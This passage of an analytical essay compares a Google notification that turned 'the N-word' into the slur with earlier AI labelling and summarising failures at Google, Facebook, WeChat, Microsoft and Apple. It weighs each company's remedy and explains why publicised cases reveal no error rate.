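Google removed the "gun" label within three days. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, said the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and had "adjusted the confidence scores". Such an adjustment can hide a label even if the model still gives "gun" a low score for a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand.

Frey said Google had found no sign that the errors were systematically linked to skin colour. A researcher at Delft University of Technology, Agathe Balayn, ran her own tests and thought this might be true. The overlay experiment shows that skin colour changed the result for one picture, but not how often this happens or whether light skin produces equally bad errors elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch later reported in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that both companies' software was still producing racist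 labels.

Facebook made a similar error in 2021. A prompt asked users who had watched a Daily Mail video featuring Black men if they wanted to "keep seeing videos about primates". Facebook called this "clearly an unacceptable error", according to the BBC's *Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'*. Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reported that the company switched off the topic recommendation feature and said it was looking into the cause.

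Facebook doesn't appear to have published what it found. The prompt more likely came from software misidentifying people as apes than from a topic list that classed humans as primates, as zoology does. Such a list should have produced the same prompt for videos of white people, and nobody seems to have reported that.

### Associations learned from other people's text

In the month that Google released Photos, people discovered that searching Google Maps for the N-word with "house" or "king" brought up the White House, where Barack Obama then lived (Refinery29, 2015). Searching for the slur with "university" brought up Howard University, a historically Black institution, according to TechRadar's *This racial slur leads Google Maps to the White House's doorstep*.

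Google said at the time that this happened because people had used the slur about these places online. Matching searches to web text helps people find a building by its nickname, but it also makes racist nicknames work as search terms. The software had recognised the places correctly and was working roughly as intended, but it relied on text that nobody had vetted for this purpose.

In *Sorry for our Google Maps search mess up*, Fitzpatrick (2015) promised a change to the ranking system, based on one Google had already developed for its main search engine. The change would reach users gradually and was meant to deal with "the majority of these searches", which allows for some exceptions. No later test of these searches seems to exist.

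Fitzpatrick, a Google vice president, apologised unconditionally "for the offense this has caused" and explained the cause under her own name. Courquet-Lesaulnier unfairly describes this as a "halfhearted" apology of the "sorry if you were offended" type.

The translation service in the Chinese messaging app WeChat gave the N-word as the English for a phrase about a Black woman who was late for work, according to a brief mention in Gizmodo Australia. WeChat apologised. Gizmodo Australia doesn't report the cause or what WeChat changed. Translation software usually learns which expressions correspond from large collections of existing text, so it could have picked up the slur that way.

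### Text in the wrong setting

In October 2022 a TikTok user called Shay asked a Google Home Mini, a small voice-controlled speaker, to play two Jay-Z songs with the slur in their titles. The speaker read both titles out in full, although it had bleeped or garbled milder swear words in other titles.

The titles were accurate, and Jay-Z is a Black artist using the form of the word that ends in "a". But it meant something different to listeners when a Google product said it in a synthetic voice. Shay joked that a "white woman in my house" was saying it.

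Shay had noticed a few years earlier that the speaker censored the slur with asterisks, according to Gizmodo's *Google Had to Stop Google Homes From Saying the N-Word*. Google apologised and released an update, and when Shay tried one of the songs again during a call with the reporter, a beep covered the word. The company didn't directly answer Gizmodo's questions about how it decided what to censor, and it never explained why the old protection had stopped working. Nobody outside Google could therefore tell whether the new one was more reliable.

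In 2023, Microsoft's news service, Microsoft Start, republished a Guardian story about Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach found dead in Sydney with head injuries. Microsoft's software added an AI-generated poll that invited readers to guess how she had died. One reader called it the "most pathetic, disgusting poll I've ever seen", according to Ars Technica's *Inserted AI-generated Microsoft poll about woman's death rankles The Guardian* (2023).

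Microsoft's software apparently had no adequate check for stories on which any poll would be cruel, however well worded. The poll also harmed the Guardian, which hadn't written it but whose name appeared beside it. Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian's publisher, asked Microsoft not to use experimental AI alongside Guardian journalism without permission and to label any AI-made additions clearly, Search Engine Land reported.

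Microsoft switched off its polls on all news articles and said it was investigating the cause, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023). It also revised its AI content policies, according to AI Incident Database's *Microsoft AI Poll Allegedly Causes Reputational Harm of The Guardian Newspaper*. None of this coverage reports the result of the investigation or a return of the polls.

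### News that never happened

The most recent of these cases, Apple's, also involved notifications. In late 2024 some iPhones began using Apple's AI to condense several notifications from the same app into one summary. In December some users received a false summary, under the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In January the feature produced false summaries that Luke Littler had won a darts final that hadn't taken place yet, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists all three errors.

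Apple first promised clearer labels, as MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) reported. This annoyed critics because a label shows who wrote a false headline but doesn't correct it. In mid-January Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders as saying the summaries should not return "until there is zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

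Apple brought back its summaries of news notifications in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system. Users could turn them on or off by category. The summaries appeared in italics with a note that Apple's AI had written them, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Anyone enabling them for news saw a warning in red that summarising "may change the meaning of original headlines", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Everyone with a compatible iPhone got the feature when iOS 26 came out that autumn, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still explains how to choose which notifications to summarise.

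Apple has said little about what it changed in the AI itself. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, the writer had noticed about one wrong summary a week across all apps in the old version, but couldn't recall any in the new one and had found no reports of new controversies. However, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported more odd news snippets from the test version. These are only impressions, but errors like the Mangione one do seem to have become less common.

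A more systematic study, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), was published 11 days before the BAFTA alert and tested the language model behind Apple's summaries. The model's summaries of 200 generated news stories mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the person was white, 64% if Black, and over 80% if Hispanic or Asian. In 900 deliberately ambiguous social situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of the size invented associations in only 6% of cases, so Apple's result was not simply an unavoidable effect of running a small model on a phone.

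AppleInsider objected that the researchers deliberately wrote vague texts and used developer tools instead of ordinary notifications. This reasonably counts against treating 15% as the error rate on real phones, where a headline usually makes clear who did what. It matters less for the ethnicity figures, because a difference between groups in otherwise identical stories is worrying whatever the overall rate.

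### Which cases resemble the BAFTA alert

Each stage of the BAFTA alert resembles a different earlier case. The replacement of "the N-word" with the slur is most like the WeChat case, in which a translator also turned an expression that wasn't a slur into one. But WeChat's software misread a phrase that described a person, while Google's probably got the meaning right, since "the N-word" does refer to the slur.

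The 2015 Google Maps error is the best comparison for where the slur may have come from. If the label on the BAFTA alert came from search queries, both errors began with people typing racist language that Google's software later treated as useful information. But Maps users had to type the slur to get the offensive result, whereas Google's software supplied the word to recipients of the BAFTA alert, who hadn't typed anything. The comparison is also weaker if the label came from a hand-made table.

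Even so, the Maps case makes it harder to excuse the BAFTA error as unforeseeable. By 2015 Google had written on its blog that ordinary web text could lead its software to connect this slur with something harmless. The engineers who built the notification system may never have read that post, but the company had more than ten years to start testing for the problem routinely.

The Home Mini case is the closest match for the filter failure. It involved the same company and the same word, and the filter caught milder words but missed the worst one. The Home Mini's protection had lapsed, which lends some support to the idea that a working notification filter stopped running in February 2026. The case differs in that Shay had asked for the songs, and the speaker was reading titles their creators had chosen.

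Facebook's prompt most closely resembles the wording of Google's notification. Both added a topic chosen by software to a stock phrase, "Keep seeing videos about" or "see more on", and the result was insulting. However, Facebook's software had probably misclassified the video, while Google's had identified the subject of the articles fairly well.

The Microsoft and Apple cases resemble the BAFTA notification mainly because a technology company's text appeared beside a news organisation's name. They are less useful for explaining the slur, because a generative model wrote Microsoft's poll and Apple's false summaries, while there is little evidence that one wrote the BAFTA label. Google's AI headlines in Discover belong with Apple's summaries because a generative model wrote them too.

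### Repairs and blocks

The table sets out how far each company's remedy dealt with the likely cause. It leaves out WeChat, whose remedy Gizmodo Australia doesn't describe.

| Case | Remedy | Effect on the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Photos | Blocked words for apes and monkeys; diversified training images | The block had none; the new images may have helped |
| Google Maps | Changed how places rank for offensive searches | Probably reduced it, though not for every search |
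| Thermometer | Adjusted confidence scores for firearms | Probably little |
| Facebook prompt | Switched off the feature | None known |
| Home Mini | Bleeped the slur | Restored the missing check, but left the reason for its lapse unexplained |
| Microsoft poll | Switched off polls on news; revised policies | Removed the unsuitable feature from news |
| Apple summaries | Suspended them, then returned them with warnings | Warnings had none; unspecified changes to the AI probably helped |

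Blocking an output can be the right choice. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the gorilla scandal, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people rarely need to label a gorilla and a wrong label does great harm. On the Home Mini, a beep fully fixed what users heard, since there was nothing wrong with the song titles. Removing polls about suspicious deaths is better than rewording them in any way.

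Blocks cover only the cases someone has thought of. Google Photos started by blocking gorillas and ended up unable to find most primates. If Google responded to the BAFTA alert only by banning the N-word from labels, the faulty link between euphemism and slur would remain, and the software might still turn "the R-word" into the insult it stands for, a slur against people with intellectual disabilities. Blocks can also stop working without anyone noticing, as the Home Mini's did.

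Google's apology refers to "improved guardrails", which normally means better checks on what a system may show. That sounds more like the block Google used in the gorilla case than the repair it made in the Maps case. Google has not specifically and publicly promised to fix the fault that replaces euphemisms, and if a block worked perfectly, the public could not tell whether Google had fixed it.

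### Why the cases don't give an error rate

Courquet-Lesaulnier's phrase "a repeat offender" is accurate in the sense that Google has made several racist errors. The record doesn't show that Google makes them more often than its competitors, or that they are becoming more or less common. Showing either would require knowing how many labels, search results and notifications each company produces, and how many go wrong in this way.

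The public can't tell from one viral post how often Google Photos applied racist labels. The app had 500 million users in 2018, according to WIRED. If each had stored 1,000 photos (an invented figure), it would have held 500 billion. At one racist label per billion photos, there would be 500 such labels, and at one per million there would be 500,000, but the public might see a single viral post in either case.

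The known cases are also unrepresentative. Most came to light because someone recognised the error, took a screenshot or video, and got a journalist's attention. Faults that companies catch in testing usually stay private, and the Nest camera's fault became known only because a former employee talked about it. Errors in languages with fewer speakers or in less popular products probably get less attention than an American slur on a Google product.

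Incident registers don't solve this, because they depend on the same publicity and on their own rules for what to include. The AI Incident Database lists *Google Home Mini Speaker Reportedly Read N-Word in Song Title Aloud*, though that failure may have involved only a faulty blocklist. It doesn't appear to list the BAFTA alert, but the OECD monitor does. Someone counting Google's racist AI errors would therefore get a different total from each register.
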